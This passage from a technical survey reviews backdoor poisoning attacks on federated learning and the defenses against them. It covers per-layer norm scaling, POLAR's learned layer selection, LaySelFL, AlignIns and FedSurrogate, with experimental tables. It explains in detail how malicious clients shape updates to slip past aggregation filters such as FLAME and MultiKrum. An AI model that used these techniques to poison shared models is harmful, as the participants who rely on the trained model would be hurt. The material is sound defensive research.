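This guarantee is weak. The kept and removed shares add up to the whole, so $c+b$ is at least 1 and $\kappa$ is at least $C^2$. A server that ignored every client and left the model unchanged would also have a squared error of at most $C^2$. The bound applies to the total error over all layers, so it doesn't prevent an attacker from concentrating that error in a few of them.

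The experiments are more encouraging, but they address a different threat. Xu and colleagues made a quarter of the clients malicious and used eight attacks. Three were simple: random updates, added noise and reversed signs. The other five were designed to evade robust aggregation, and one of them was the small-shift attack from *A Little Is Enough*, in the version that damages the model. These are the average accuracies across all eight attacks on IID data, using ResNet18:

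| Defense | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 53.1% | 28.2% |
| MultiKrum | 71.0% | 40.8% |
| Bulyan | 71.3% | 44.7% |
| SignGuard, which filters whole updates by length and signs | 85.7% | 61.2% |
| LASA | 88.6% | 63.6% |

LASA also led on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, with 56.0% accuracy under the attack tested there, compared with 51.9% for SignGuard and 26.3% for MultiKrum. Most of the benefit came from its two per-layer tests. In an ablation on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, the two tests together averaged 86.2% accuracy, and removing small entries before applying them raised this only to 86.3%. Under an attack that keeps malicious updates close to honest ones, FEMNIST accuracy was 40.5% with the norm test alone and 84.3% with the sign test alone. The norm test did better than the sign test against added noise.

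All eight attacks were untargeted, meaning they tried to lower the model's general accuracy. None planted a backdoor or chose particular layers to poison. Xu and colleagues measured success by accuracy on clean test data, which a working backdoor would barely change.

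## Attacks that fit each layer to honest values (2025 and 2026)

A limit on each layer's norm, like the one in LASA, should make it harder to hide a backdoor in a few layers, because the ordinary layers no longer mask the change there. In 2025, Yang and colleagues described *layer-wise gradient alignment*, an attack that can meet such a limit without choosing layers. The malicious client poisons the whole network, then shrinks each layer of its update to a norm that honest training might have produced.

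### One scaling factor per layer

The client needs a reference length for every layer. It can't see the other clients' updates, but like the attacker in Neurotoxin, it can use the last global update, $G_t$, as a guide. After each pass over its poisoned data, the client compares every layer $l$ of its own update $\Delta_m$ with the same layer of $G_t$ and multiplies it by

$$S^{(l)} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\lVert G_t^{(l)} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_m^{(l)} \rVert}\right).$$

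The client shrinks any layer that is longer than its reference to the reference length and leaves shorter layers unchanged. It then trains for another pass, starting from the shrunken update, so the layers can readjust to one another. It shrinks them again before sending the result.

An invented network with three layers shows how this differs from scaling the whole update by one factor. The numbers are norms.

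| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous global update | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Poisoned update | 12 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| After one factor, 7/13 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 7 |
| After separate factors, ½, ½ and 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Both scaled updates have a norm of 7, so a norm check on the whole update gives the same result for both. Scaling every layer by the single factor leaves layers 1 and 2 about 8% over their references, which a norm limit on each layer would catch. It also cuts layer 3's norm almost in half, although that layer was not over its reference, and this needlessly weakens the backdoor if it depends on layer 3.

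Yang and colleagues found the same mismatch in a real network, VGG19, when they recorded the layer norms of honest and malicious updates every 50 rounds. Some layers had norms several times larger than others, and the ratio of malicious to honest norms varied across layers. Any single factor would therefore fit some layers badly.

### Equal acceptance, unequal success

Yang and colleagues trained on non-IID data for 300 rounds. Each round used ten of 100 clients, one of them malicious. The table compares the two kinds of scaling under plain averaging, FLAME and Multi-Metrics. Multi-Metrics combines three distances over the whole update and keeps only three of the ten clients' updates.

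| Network and data | Scaling | Success, plain averaging | Success, FLAME | Accepted by FLAME | Success, Multi-Metrics | Accepted by Multi-Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | One factor | 90.1% | 45.8% | 90% | 83.6% | 65% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Per layer | 96.2% | 97.5% | 90% | 97.1% | 67% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | One factor | 93.4% | 85.3% | 89% | 95.5% | 80% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Per layer | 97.2% | 98.2% | 88% | 97.9% | 79% |
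| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | One factor | 73.3% | 85.9% | 95% | 95.1% | 90% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Per layer | 96.7% | 99.9% | 97% | 97.1% | 92% |

Without scaling, both filters accepted about 1% of the malicious updates and the backdoor failed. Scaling the whole update by one factor was enough to get past the filters. Scaling each layer by its own factor hardly changed the acceptance rates but kept the backdoor strong. The largest difference in backdoor success was for VGG19 under FLAME, which accepted 90% of both kinds of update. The success rate there was 97% with per-layer scaling and 46% with one factor.

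The gap may have been so large against FLAME because its server adds noise of the same size to every parameter. A single factor leaves some layers with much smaller changes than they need, which the noise could mask more easily. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

On CIFAR-100, both kinds of scaling worked better with a filter than without one. A malicious update has a weight of one tenth under plain averaging, but if it passes the filter, its weight rises to about one sixth under FLAME and one third under Multi-Metrics, because the filters discard so many honest updates.

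### What confinement costs

Layer-wise gradient alignment poisons every layer and still gets past these filters, so an attacker can avoid detection without confining a backdoor to critical layers. Confining the backdoor also weakens it. The next table compares alignment with Zhuang and colleagues' layer-wise poisoning attack, using results from Yang and colleagues, who ran both. Each cell gives the average success rate of layer-wise poisoning, then that of alignment. DnC, the only defense in the table not introduced earlier, checks for updates that lie far out along the direction in which the clients' updates vary most.

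| Server's rule | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.6% → 96.2% | 95.1% → 97.2% | 61.9% → 96.7% |
| MultiKrum | 76.4% → 96.0% | 92.4% → 97.0% | 89.2% → 94.4% |
| FLTrust | 96.6% → 96.7% | 95.5% → 91.9% | 87.5% → 98.5% |
| FLAME | 78.9% → 97.5% | 89.7% → 97.5% | 72.9% → 99.9% |
| DnC | 93.6% → 96.9% | 94.5% → 97.3% | 63.4% → 98.1% |
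| RLR | 91.6% → 97.4% | 89.4% → 98.0% | 83.8% → 100.0% |

An attack's strength is clearest under plain averaging, because the server doesn't filter updates. On CIFAR-100, an unconstrained attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. Scaling each layer lowered that rate by three percentage points, while confining the attack to part of the model lowered it by 38.

Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to layer-wise poisoning, which discards the backdoor information in the other layers. How the attacker chooses the critical layers may add to the loss. Layer Substitution Analysis stops once the chosen layers nearly reproduce the backdoor in the attacker's own model, but plain averaging then reduces the change to a tenth of its size, so layers that were barely sufficient before averaging may be insufficient afterwards.

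On ResNet18 with ten classes, the two attacks performed similarly, though layer-wise poisoning did slightly better under FLTrust. It was also somewhat harder for the strictest filters to detect. MultiKrum accepted it in 63% to 91% of rounds, depending on the setting, compared with 56% to 83% for alignment. On VGG19, Multi-Metrics accepted layer-wise poisoning 80% of the time and alignment 60%. Alignment's lower acceptance rates did not decide the outcome, because its backdoor survived the rounds in which the server rejected its updates.

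Alignment's extra strength matters more when the attacker takes part less often. With a malicious client in every fifth round, alignment still planted a working backdoor under MultiKrum and FLAME, while layer-wise poisoning lost nearly all its effect, especially on CIFAR-100. Part of alignment's strength may come from longer training, since the malicious client made six passes over its data and honest clients made two.

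Scaling also combines easily with attacks that optimise the trigger, because it changes only the update. Yang and colleagues added it to three such attacks. Under FLAME, it raised IBA's success rate from 3% to 98% and Cerp's from 30% to nearly 100%. The third attack, A3FL, already reached 95% without scaling.

### Limits on length leave the direction free

By construction, an aligned update passes any check that caps each layer at the norm of the previous global update. It will usually pass a looser cap based on individual clients too, because averaging cancels noise and makes the global update shorter than the updates that went into it. In the earlier notation, let $g^{(l)}$ be the part of layer $l$ that honest clients share, and let the layer have $d_l$ coordinates, each with noise of standard deviation $s$. An honest client's layer then has a squared norm of about $\lVert g^{(l)}\rVert^2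 + d_l s^2$, while the average of ten has

$$\lVert g^{(l)}\rVert^2 + \frac{d_l s^2}{10} .$$

If the shared part and the noise contribute equally to the honest client's squared norm, the aligned layer's norm is at most 74% of an honest layer's.

That shortness could expose the attacker if a test has a lower limit as well as an upper one. LASA has such a test, and its CIFAR-10 experiments set both limits at one standard deviation from the median. A layer 26% too short would fail if honest norms in that layer had a standard deviation of 10%, but would pass if the standard deviation were 30%. Non-IID data widen the spread of honest norms, and an attacker could also take its reference lengths from its own clean training instead of the global update. Yang and colleagues did not test LASA, so how often it would reject an aligned layer is unknown.

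Distance checks have a different problem with short updates. Suppose a malicious update is at right angles to every honest one and as long as an average of four honest updates, the number that MultiKrum keeps. Its squared distance from an honest update is

$$\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 + ds^2\right) + \left(\lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{ds^2}{4}\right) = 2\lVert g\rVert^2 + 1.25\,ds^2 ,$$

compared with $2ds^2$ between two honest updates. The malicious update is the closer of the two whenever $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is below $0.375\,ds^2$. Under these assumptions, that is the case when honest updates are more than about 74 degrees apart.

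The same calculation works within a single layer, so MultiKrum run separately on each layer could accept an aligned layer that has no direction in common with honest training, as long as the honest versions of that layer are far apart. Zhuang and colleagues found that this check could at least single out the last layer of their own attack in ResNet18. An attacker who controls the length of every layer may avoid even that detection.

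The attack's alignment does not control each layer's direction, which a defense could check. Despite the attack's name, its scaling rule does not use angles. It multiplies each layer by a positive number, which leaves the direction unchanged, so a layer at right angles to honest training stays that way. Yang and colleagues compared directions only over the whole update, where the malicious client's cosine distance from the other clients was close to that of honest clients. A small layer has little effect on that distance.

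*FedSurrogate*, a defense from 2026, looks for layers in which clients' directions diverge. But if honest clients' versions of a layer are already 75 or 80 degrees apart, a malicious version at 90 degrees is hard to pick out.

### Learning which layers to poison

Other researchers also targeted a small set of layers but tried to choose it better. Yu and colleagues criticise Layer Substitution Analysis for ranking layers one at a time, which ignores how they depend on each other. They found that the number of layers it selected in ResNet18 varied widely from round to round. Testing every possible set would avoid the problem, but the number of sets doubles with each added layer.

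POLAR uses reinforcement learning to choose which layers to poison. The malicious client gives each layer a probability of being poisoned and uses these probabilities to draw random sets of layers. For each set, it copies the poisoned versions of those layers into its clean model and measures the backdoor success rate. It then raises the probability of layers that appeared in successful sets, while a penalty lowers all the probabilities to keep the set small. The client carries the probabilities over to the next round.

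The reward measures only how well the backdoor works in the client's own model. Unlike layer-wise poisoning, POLAR does not simulate the server's filter and relies on the penalty to avoid detection. In one comparison on ResNet18 under RLR, the attack used eight layers without a penalty and succeeded 76% of the time. A moderate penalty reduced the set to five layers and raised success to 91%. A stronger penalty also gave five layers, but success fell to 38%, so the attack evidently depends on which layers are chosen and not just on how many.

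POLAR helped most in VGG19, where layer-wise poisoning had been least reliable. Under MultiKrum, average success on non-IID data rose from 41% to 83%, although the acceptance rate rose only from 39% to 49%. Under FLAME, success rose from 60% to 76%. In ResNet18, the two attacks were within four points of each other under both filters.

### Training the poisoned layers to fit

Foroughi and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the poor fit between copied poisoned layers and the clean layers around them. In their *Layer Smoothing Attack*, the client trains the copied layers further on poisoned data, then fills the remaining layers with an average of clean models, as in layer-wise poisoning. "Smoothing" here means making the layers work together, not evening out their values.

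The attack puts no limit on how far the copied layers may move during this extra training. Their resemblance to honest layers is therefore left to chance, and a norm limit on each layer might catch them. FLAME, which compares whole models, accepted the updates more often than those of layer-wise poisoning:

| Network | Accepted by FLAME, layer-wise poisoning → smoothing | Success under FLAME | Success under MultiKrum |
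|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 57.0% → 89.5% | 82.1% → 97.0% | 84.2% → 92.0% |
| VGG19 | 65.5% → 97.0% | 92.5% → 93.0% | 56.8% → 88.1% |
| Small CNN | 46.5% → 97.0% | 65.6% → 66.3% | 70.8% → 75.3% |

*Success rates are from the best run.*

In VGG19 and the small CNN, FLAME accepted many more malicious updates, but this had almost no effect on the backdoor. This matches the earlier finding that an attacker whose updates are accepted every second round can maintain a backdoor about as well as one whose updates are accepted nearly every time. In VGG19, the attack did worst against FLTrust, reaching 71%, close to the plain attack's 67%.

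Foroughi and colleagues conclude that smoothing doesn't significantly reduce main-task accuracy. In ResNet18, accuracy was higher with the attack than without it under five of six rules, by up to five points under MultiKrum. But they give two different figures for the attacked model under FLTrust, 75.2% and 70.0%, so gaps of this size may only reflect differences between runs.

### Limiting the poisoned and the clean layers

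In *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that backdoored models differ most from clean ones early in an attack, before the global model has learned the backdoor. Their method, LaySelFL, trains the backdoor into the most sensitive layers, with a penalty that keeps the model close to the global one, and clips the changes in the other layers. They report that this makes attacks 25% more effective and reduces the effectiveness of defenses to 4%.

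An unofficial summary, Papernotes' *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks*, gives details of the design. The client trains one copy of the model on clean data and one on poisoned data, then scores each layer by summing the absolute changes in its parameters. It divides the highest-scoring layers into groups and poisons one group per round. In the other layers, it caps the change in each weight.

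This score differs from Layer Substitution Analysis, which measures how swapping a layer affects the backdoor. A sum of absolute changes tends to grow with the number of parameters, so a large convolutional layer can score high even if each weight barely moves and the backdoor doesn't depend on it. According to the summary, convolutional layers were indeed the most sensitive in ResNet18.

The attack also selects many layers. According to the summary, it treats 60 layers of ResNet18 as sensitive by default. ResNet18 has 62 weight matrices and bias vectors, or 122 stored arrays if the running statistics of its normalisation layers are included. Over several rounds, the attack therefore poisons either nearly all of these or about half, depending on which count applies, but only some of them at a time.

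Papernotes also explains the headline figures. The tests covered 60 combinations of dataset, network, attack and defense, and counted an attack as blocked if its success rate was below 10%. The share of blocked attacks fell from 26.6% to 4%. This is a low bar for success, as some of the results on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 show:

| Defense | Attack | Success without LaySelFL | Success with LaySelFL |
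|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | A3FL | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| MultiKrum | BadNets | 3.0% | 53.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | A3FL | 1.4% | 76.2% |
| Multi-Metrics | BadNets | 4.2% | 18.4% |
| FoolsGold | BadNets | 98.4% | 55.2% |

The fourth row counts as a new success, although the backdoor fails on four out of five triggered images. Under FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar, the original attack worked and LaySelFL weakened it.

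The penalty accounts for some of the lost strength. With four malicious clients, BadNets reached 54% under MultiKrum with the full method and 96% without the penalty. Under Multi-Metrics, it reached 28% and 92%, respectively. Both defenses measure distance, which the penalty was supposed to hide, but against them it weakened the attack more than it helped. According to the summary, the penalty was needed elsewhere, especially with photographs of house numbers.

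### Persistence and the problem of comparing attacks

*Persistent and Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Layerwise Model Poisoning*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, describes an attack with the same goal as Neurotoxin. The malicious client takes part only briefly and poisons selected layers so that the backdoor survives later honest training. The paper reports high and lasting success on CIFAR-10, EMNIST and Reddit text. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, layer-wise poisoning lost most of its effect when the attacker appeared only every fifth round, so choosing layers does not guarantee durability.

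These attacks can't be ranked by success rate across papers, because results for their shared baseline, layer-wise poisoning, vary too much. On VGG19 under MultiKrum, the baseline's success rate was nearly twice as high in Yang and colleagues' tests as in Yu and colleagues', although the two papers share most of their authors and use similar settings. The settings of the LaySelFL tests differ even more, with about a third of clients malicious (six of 19), compared with a tenth in the tests of alignment, POLAR and smoothing.

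### Which defenses looked inside the update

Most defenses in these experiments measure whole updates. Only a few look at layers, coordinates or signs.

| Attack | Layers poisoned | What keeps the update near honest values | Finer-grained defenses tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise gradient alignment | All | A norm limit on each layer | RLR, DeepSight |
| POLAR | A small, learned set | A penalty on the number of layers | RLR |
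| Layer Smoothing Attack | Critical layers | Averaged clean models in the other layers | Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean |
| LaySelFL | Sensitive layers, in rotation | A distance penalty, and clipping in the other layers | AlignIns |

The coordinate-wise rules did little in ResNet18, even against the plain attack, which reached 66% under the median and 68% under the trimmed mean, compared with 71% under plain averaging. The Layer Smoothing Attack reached 93% under the median and 96% under the trimmed mean.

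In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, RLR stopped the plain attack almost completely, but the aligned attack succeeded nearly every time. This is surprising because RLR counts signs, and multiplying a layer by a positive number doesn't change them. One possible reason is that a long malicious update dominates the average in many coordinates, so when the server reverses them, it pushes the model away from the backdoor. With a shorter update, the same reversals would push the model away less. The repeated training between scalings may also change the signs.

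DeepSight, which examines the output layer, is the only defense in the table that singles out a layer. Yang and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of layer-wise poisoning, which is confined to a few layers, to about 1% on CIFAR-100, where seven other defenses had failed. It did not stop the alignment attack, which targets all layers and had a success rate of at least 94% in all three settings.

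Scaling alone doesn't explain how the attack evades DeepSight, since DeepSight's count of strongly changed classes hardly depends on the update's length. The backdoor's strength may matter more. Once the global model labels triggered images as the attacker wants, further training on them produces only small errors, and the target class's row no longer changes much more than the others. A weaker backdoor has to be relearned every round, so the target row still stands out. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

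AlignIns, the defense in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), compares the directions of updates at several levels of detail, including the signs of parameters, so it is the most relevant test of LaySelFL. But in the ResNet18 result that Papernotes gives, the original A3FL attack already succeeded 100% of the time against AlignIns. With LaySelFL it succeeded 93% of the time, so this result doesn't show that layer selection helps an attack get past AlignIns.

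## Defenses that choose which layers or signs to compare (2025 and 2026)

Yang and colleagues' scaling attack controls the length of each layer of a malicious update but not its direction. A server could therefore compare directions, and only in the parts of an update where a backdoor is most likely to show. AlignIns (2025) tests individual signs as well as overall direction. FedSurrogate (May 2026) finds the layers where clients' updates differ most and compares clients in those layers.

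### AlignIns tests directions and signs

Xu, Zhang and Hu, who had also designed LASA, describe AlignIns in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. The server computes two numbers for each client. The direction test uses the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the current global model:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot w_t}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert} .$$

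FLTrust needs clean data to produce its reference direction, while AlignIns uses the model itself. Xu and colleagues expect malicious clients' cosines to be similar to each other and different from those of honest clients.

For the sign test, the server finds the majority sign $p[k]$ among all clients' updates in every coordinate $k$. It then takes the set $T_i$ of the 30% of coordinates where client $i$'s own update is largest, and computes the share that agree with the majority:

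$$\rho_i = \frac{\#\{k \in T_i : \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_i[k]) = p[k]\}}{\#T_i} .$$

In an update with 100 coordinates, the server would look at the 30 largest entries, and if 21 of them had the majority sign, $\rho_i$ would be 0.7. RLR counts votes in every coordinate, including the many where honest clients' signs are nearly random. Keeping only large entries should remove much of that noise.

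The server scores both numbers as LASA does and rejects a client if either lies more than one standard deviation from the median. It then clips the remaining updates to their median norm and averages them.

AlignIns examines individual signs but combines them into one score per client, the share that match the majority, so changes to a small layer can still go undetected. In ResNet18, the largest 30% of coordinates would number about 3.35 million. Even if all 5,120 output weights were among them and flipped away from the majority sign, the share would fall by only 0.15 percentage points.

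Xu and colleagues used 20 clients in most experiments, four of them malicious. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data with a ResNet9 network, Neurotoxin succeeded at most 2.7% of the time against AlignIns, compared with 42% to 77% under plain averaging. Their version of Neurotoxin masked 25% of the coordinates, the same oversized mask that weakened the attack in the Lockdown experiments. AlignIns also did well with 100 clients, 20 of whom took part in each round. On non-IID data, BadNets succeeded 1.9% of the time against AlignIns, compared with 99.9% against Lockdown.

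An ablation with BadNets on CIFAR-10 suggests that the two tests deserve only part of the credit:

| Part of AlignIns | Backdoor success, IID | Backdoor success, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Direction test only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both tests | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both tests, then clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

On non-IID data, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time after both tests, and norm clipping, which treats the update as a whole, provided the rest of the reduction. The tests' limits also need careful tuning. Doubling both to two standard deviations raised the success rate of BadNets to 57%. Tightening only the direction test, to half a standard deviation, raised the success rate from 2% to 64% for an attack that keeps malicious models close to the global one. A stricter limit can evidently remove honest clients and leave malicious ones.

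Xu and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks. In one, each malicious client copied the signs of a randomly chosen honest update. In the other, it matched the majority sign everywhere, which gave it a $\rho_i$ of 1 and made it an outlier. Neither backdoor succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. But the server checks for values far from the median in either direction, and neither attack aimed for the median, which is an attacker's natural target. The reported accuracies also match those on IID data, where one of the two tests alone had been enough.

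### Why AlignIns fails in other hands

Later results for AlignIns vary widely. Its designers had reported an attack success rate of 0.01% for BadNets on Fashion-MNIST. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) reports 2.7% to 8.4% for the same attack across three settings. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues measured 95% for a similar centralized attack on non-IID data.

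The gap is just as wide for Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10, where Abacha and colleagues measured 93%. Like Xu and colleagues, they used 20 clients, 20% of them malicious, and divided the data unevenly by the same procedure. But they trained ResNet18 instead of ResNet9, used a different trigger, and let malicious clients make five passes over their data while honest clients made two.

The one-standard-deviation limit may explain why the same rule works very well in some cases and very badly in others. Suppose 16 honest clients have nearly equal values and four malicious clients share a value at distance $D$ from them. The standard deviation is then about $0.4D$. The attackers score about 2.5 and fail the test, while honest clients pass as long as they vary by less than $0.4D$. But if the attackers' values overlap with the honest ones, the standard deviation reflects only ordinary variation. With independent,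 normally distributed measurements, the two tests would reject about 53% of all clients, whether honest or malicious.

Abacha and colleagues' detection rates fit both cases. On CIFAR-100, AlignIns caught every malicious client in the centralized attack and rejected only 6% of honest ones. On CIFAR-10 under Neurotoxin, it rejected 30.5% of malicious clients and 41.9% of honest ones, which is worse than rejecting clients at random.

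They attribute such failures to attacks like Neurotoxin, which they say preserve the overall direction of the update. Their results don't fit this explanation well. On CIFAR-10, AlignIns did almost as badly against the ordinary centralized attack (88%) as against Neurotoxin, and on MNIST it stopped Neurotoxin but not the centralized attack. On IID CIFAR-10 data, it held Neurotoxin to 0.3%. Differences between honest clients seem to matter more than Neurotoxin's choice of coordinates.

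### FedSurrogate looks for layers in dispute

Abacha and colleagues start from the idea that malicious clients push certain layers towards the backdoor while honest clients don't, so clients should disagree more about the direction of those layers. In each round, the server gives every layer $l$ the average cosine distance between all pairs of the $n$ clients:

$$d_l = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left( 1 - \frac{\Delta_i^{(l)} \cdot \Delta_j^{(l)}}{\lVert \Delta_i^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert \Delta_j^{(l)}\rVert} \right).$$

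It divides each $d_l$ by the median over all layers and selects the five layers with the highest scores.

In the invented example below, one of the five clients is malicious, so four of the ten client pairs include the attacker. The server can compute only the last two columns.

| Layer | Distance between honest clients | Distance from honest clients to the attacker | Average over ten pairs | Score |
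|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

If the server selected two layers, it would choose 5 and 4. Layer 4 separates the attacker from the honest clients. Layer 5 ranks higher because the score measures disagreement regardless of its cause, but it is useless for detection because all the clients disagree there. This might happen in the output layer when clients hold different classes.

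A lone attacker also has less effect on the score in a larger group. Among 20 clients, 64 of the 190 pairs (34%) mix an honest and a malicious client when there are four attackers, but only 19 (10%) do when there is one.

The server then joins the selected layers into one vector per client and, like FLAME, clusters the clients by cosine distance with HDBSCAN. It trusts the majority cluster and treats all other clients as suspects. Large layers can still outweigh small ones within the joined vector. For example, ResNet18 has three convolutional layers with 2.36 million weights each, and if all three were among the five selected layers, the server would be comparing at least 63% of the network's weights.

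### Correcting the first verdict

Clustering rejects many honest clients when their data differ, so FedSurrogate scores the clients again on a fixed set of layers. In ResNet18, the set includes most of the middle of the network and the output layer, but not the last group of convolutional layers, which holds about three quarters of the parameters. Let $u_i$ be client $i$'s update in the chosen layers and $\bar u$ the average over all clients, weighted by how much data they have. The score is

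$$s_i = \frac{(u_i - \bar u)\cdot \bar u}{\lVert u_i - \bar u\rVert\,\lVert \bar u\rVert} .$$

This extends the first filter of FedGrad, which uses the same cosine on the last layer alone. The server rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and averages each client's scores over all rounds so far. It moves trusted clients with unusually high averages to the suspect group, then moves suspects to the trusted group if their average is no higher than the suspects' median or 0.4, whichever is lower.

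Abacha and colleagues describe a high score as a mark of honesty, which is the reverse of what these rules assume. The rules make more sense when the numerator is expanded:

$$(u_i - \bar u)\cdot \bar u = u_i\cdot\bar u - \lVert\bar u\rVert^2 .$$

A client's score is positive only if the client moves further than average in the shared direction. The malicious clients in these experiments could easily get high scores because they trained for two and a half times as many passes as the honest ones and also helped to set the average.

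An attacker who sent a smaller update would get a better score. An update at right angles to $\bar u$ has a numerator of $-\lVert\bar u\rVert^2$, so its score is negative and the server would tend to rescue it. Yang and colleagues' per-layer scaling also shortens updates, so this stage might have difficulty stopping it, but Abacha and colleagues did not test that attack.

FedSurrogate replaces the five selected layers of each client that remains under suspicion with those of the most similar trusted client, and keeps the client's other layers. These repaired models get a weight of 0.3 in the average, rescued clients 0.7 and trusted clients 1. With 11 trusted, five rescued and four malicious clients, the malicious clients' other layers would have a combined weight of 7.6%, down from 20% under plain averaging. If the server selected the wrong layers, some of the backdoor would still reach the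 global model.

### Six server rules under Neurotoxin

The main experiments used non-IID data, 20 clients and 100 rounds, with every client taking part each time. Four clients were malicious and poisoned 30% of their data. These are some of the results for Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10:

| Server's rule | Backdoor success rate | Main-task accuracy | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
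| Plain averaging | 99.5% | 89.7% | – | – |
| FLAME | 1.3% | 83.5% | 100% | 31.9% |
| FoolsGold | 1.5% | 86.1% | 99.3% | 32.5% |
| FedSurrogate | 2.1% | 86.9% | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| AlignIns | 93.2% | 87.2% | 30.5% | 41.9% |
| FedGrad | 99.9% | 82.3% | 1.0% | 98.0% |

FLAME, which compares whole models, stopped the attack, but FedGrad, which concentrates on the last layer, missed it almost completely. A finer check is therefore not always better. FLAME's success fits the earlier calculation that Neurotoxin's mask can leave a wide angle between a malicious update and the global update.

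FedGrad flagged nearly every honest client and almost no malicious ones, which suggests that it classified the attackers as the honest group. This could happen if an attacker had the lowest Krum score, because FedGrad's second filter uses that score to determine which clients to treat as honest. Abacha and colleagues don't give a cause for the reversal, which was just as complete on CIFAR-100.

Comparing last layers can sometimes work. According to Xu and colleagues, FoolsGold also does this. It penalises similar updates, and they point out that a shared Neurotoxin mask makes malicious updates more similar. But FoolsGold had no effect on any of the three attacks on Fashion-MNIST, where the backdoors succeeded about 97% of the time.

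FedSurrogate's advantage over FLAME is that it flagged fewer honest clients, between one and two per round. FLAME's 32% false-alarm rate again follows almost directly from its majority rule. If it keeps only 11 of the 20 clients, it rejects the four malicious ones and five of the 16 honest ones, or 31%.

It is less clear how much flagging fewer honest clients helps the global model. Abacha and colleagues attribute FLAME's low accuracy to excessive rejection, but FLAME also adds noise to every parameter. On CIFAR-100, averaged over three attacks, its accuracy was 13.0 points below plain averaging's with non-IID data and 11.5 points below with IID data. Losing a few clients should matter much less when clients have similar data, so noise probably causes most of the loss. On CIFAR-10, AlignIns flagged five times as many honest clients as FedSurrogate and still had slightly higher accuracy. Fewer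 false alarms may mainly benefit the clients who would otherwise be excluded.

FedSurrogate set its limit for rescuing suspects at 0.4 based on a test on CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in the comparison. In that test, a limit of 0.3 wrongly flagged about 15% of honest clients, compared with 4% at 0.4. The defense also needs honest clients to outnumber malicious ones by a wide margin. The success rate of a centralized backdoor stayed below 2% with up to 35% of clients malicious, then rose to 15% when 40% were malicious and 75% when 45% were.

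### Attacks on chosen layers, and adaptive attacks

None of the attacks in the main comparison targets particular layers, although FedSurrogate's design assumes that backdoors concentrate in a few of them. Abacha and colleagues ran Zhuang and colleagues' layer-wise poisoning separately, along with two attacks of their own, and only against FedSurrogate:

| Attack | Dataset | Backdoor success rate | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged |
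|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise poisoning | CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 95.5% | 16.4% |
| Cosine matching | CIFAR-10 | 1.3% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Cosine matching in four layers | CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 99.8% | 3.1% |
| Layer-wise poisoning | CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 1.8% |
| Cosine matching | CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Cosine matching in four layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 100% | 1.2% |

This is encouraging, since MultiKrum and FLAME had accepted most layer-wise poisoning updates in earlier experiments on ResNet18. But on CIFAR-10 there were twice as many false alarms as under Neurotoxin. Without results for FLAME or plain averaging in the same setup, it also isn't clear how strong the attack was there, or how much the choice of layers helped stop it.

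In the cosine-matching attack, the malicious client also trains a clean model and penalises any difference in direction between the clean and poisoned versions of each layer. A variant poisons only the four layers where the two versions are most alike. Those layers may contribute least to the backdoor, so this attack could be weak even without a defense.

FedSurrogate flagged both attacks more reliably than layer-wise poisoning on CIFAR-10, so neither is a good test of FedSurrogate's worst case. An attacker with full knowledge of the defense would also try to imitate the second-stage score. Averaging scores over many rounds makes this harder, but the server must then recognise returning clients, and AlignIns was designed for anonymous clients.

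In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) put older defenses through a more demanding test, in which the attacker saw the server's rule, its settings and every honest update before the malicious clients had to respond. Four malicious clients out of 20 broke each of 13 defenses, and sometimes one was enough. They argue that any filter that lets the model learn must accept updates close enough to the honest ones. They therefore combined a filter with a step that removes weak backdoors by training the global model further on a small clean dataset. Three such combinations, built on Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics, withstood every attack they tried.

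### Secure aggregation hides the updates

AlignIns needs the signs of each client's update, and FedSurrogate needs the angle between every pair of clients' updates in every layer. Secure aggregation hides both from the server. In a simple version, two clients agree on a random vector $r$, and one sends $\Delta_1 + r$ while the other sends $\Delta_2 - r$. Each message looks random by itself, but $r$ cancels when the server adds them. Real protocols extend this to many clients and handle clients that drop out.

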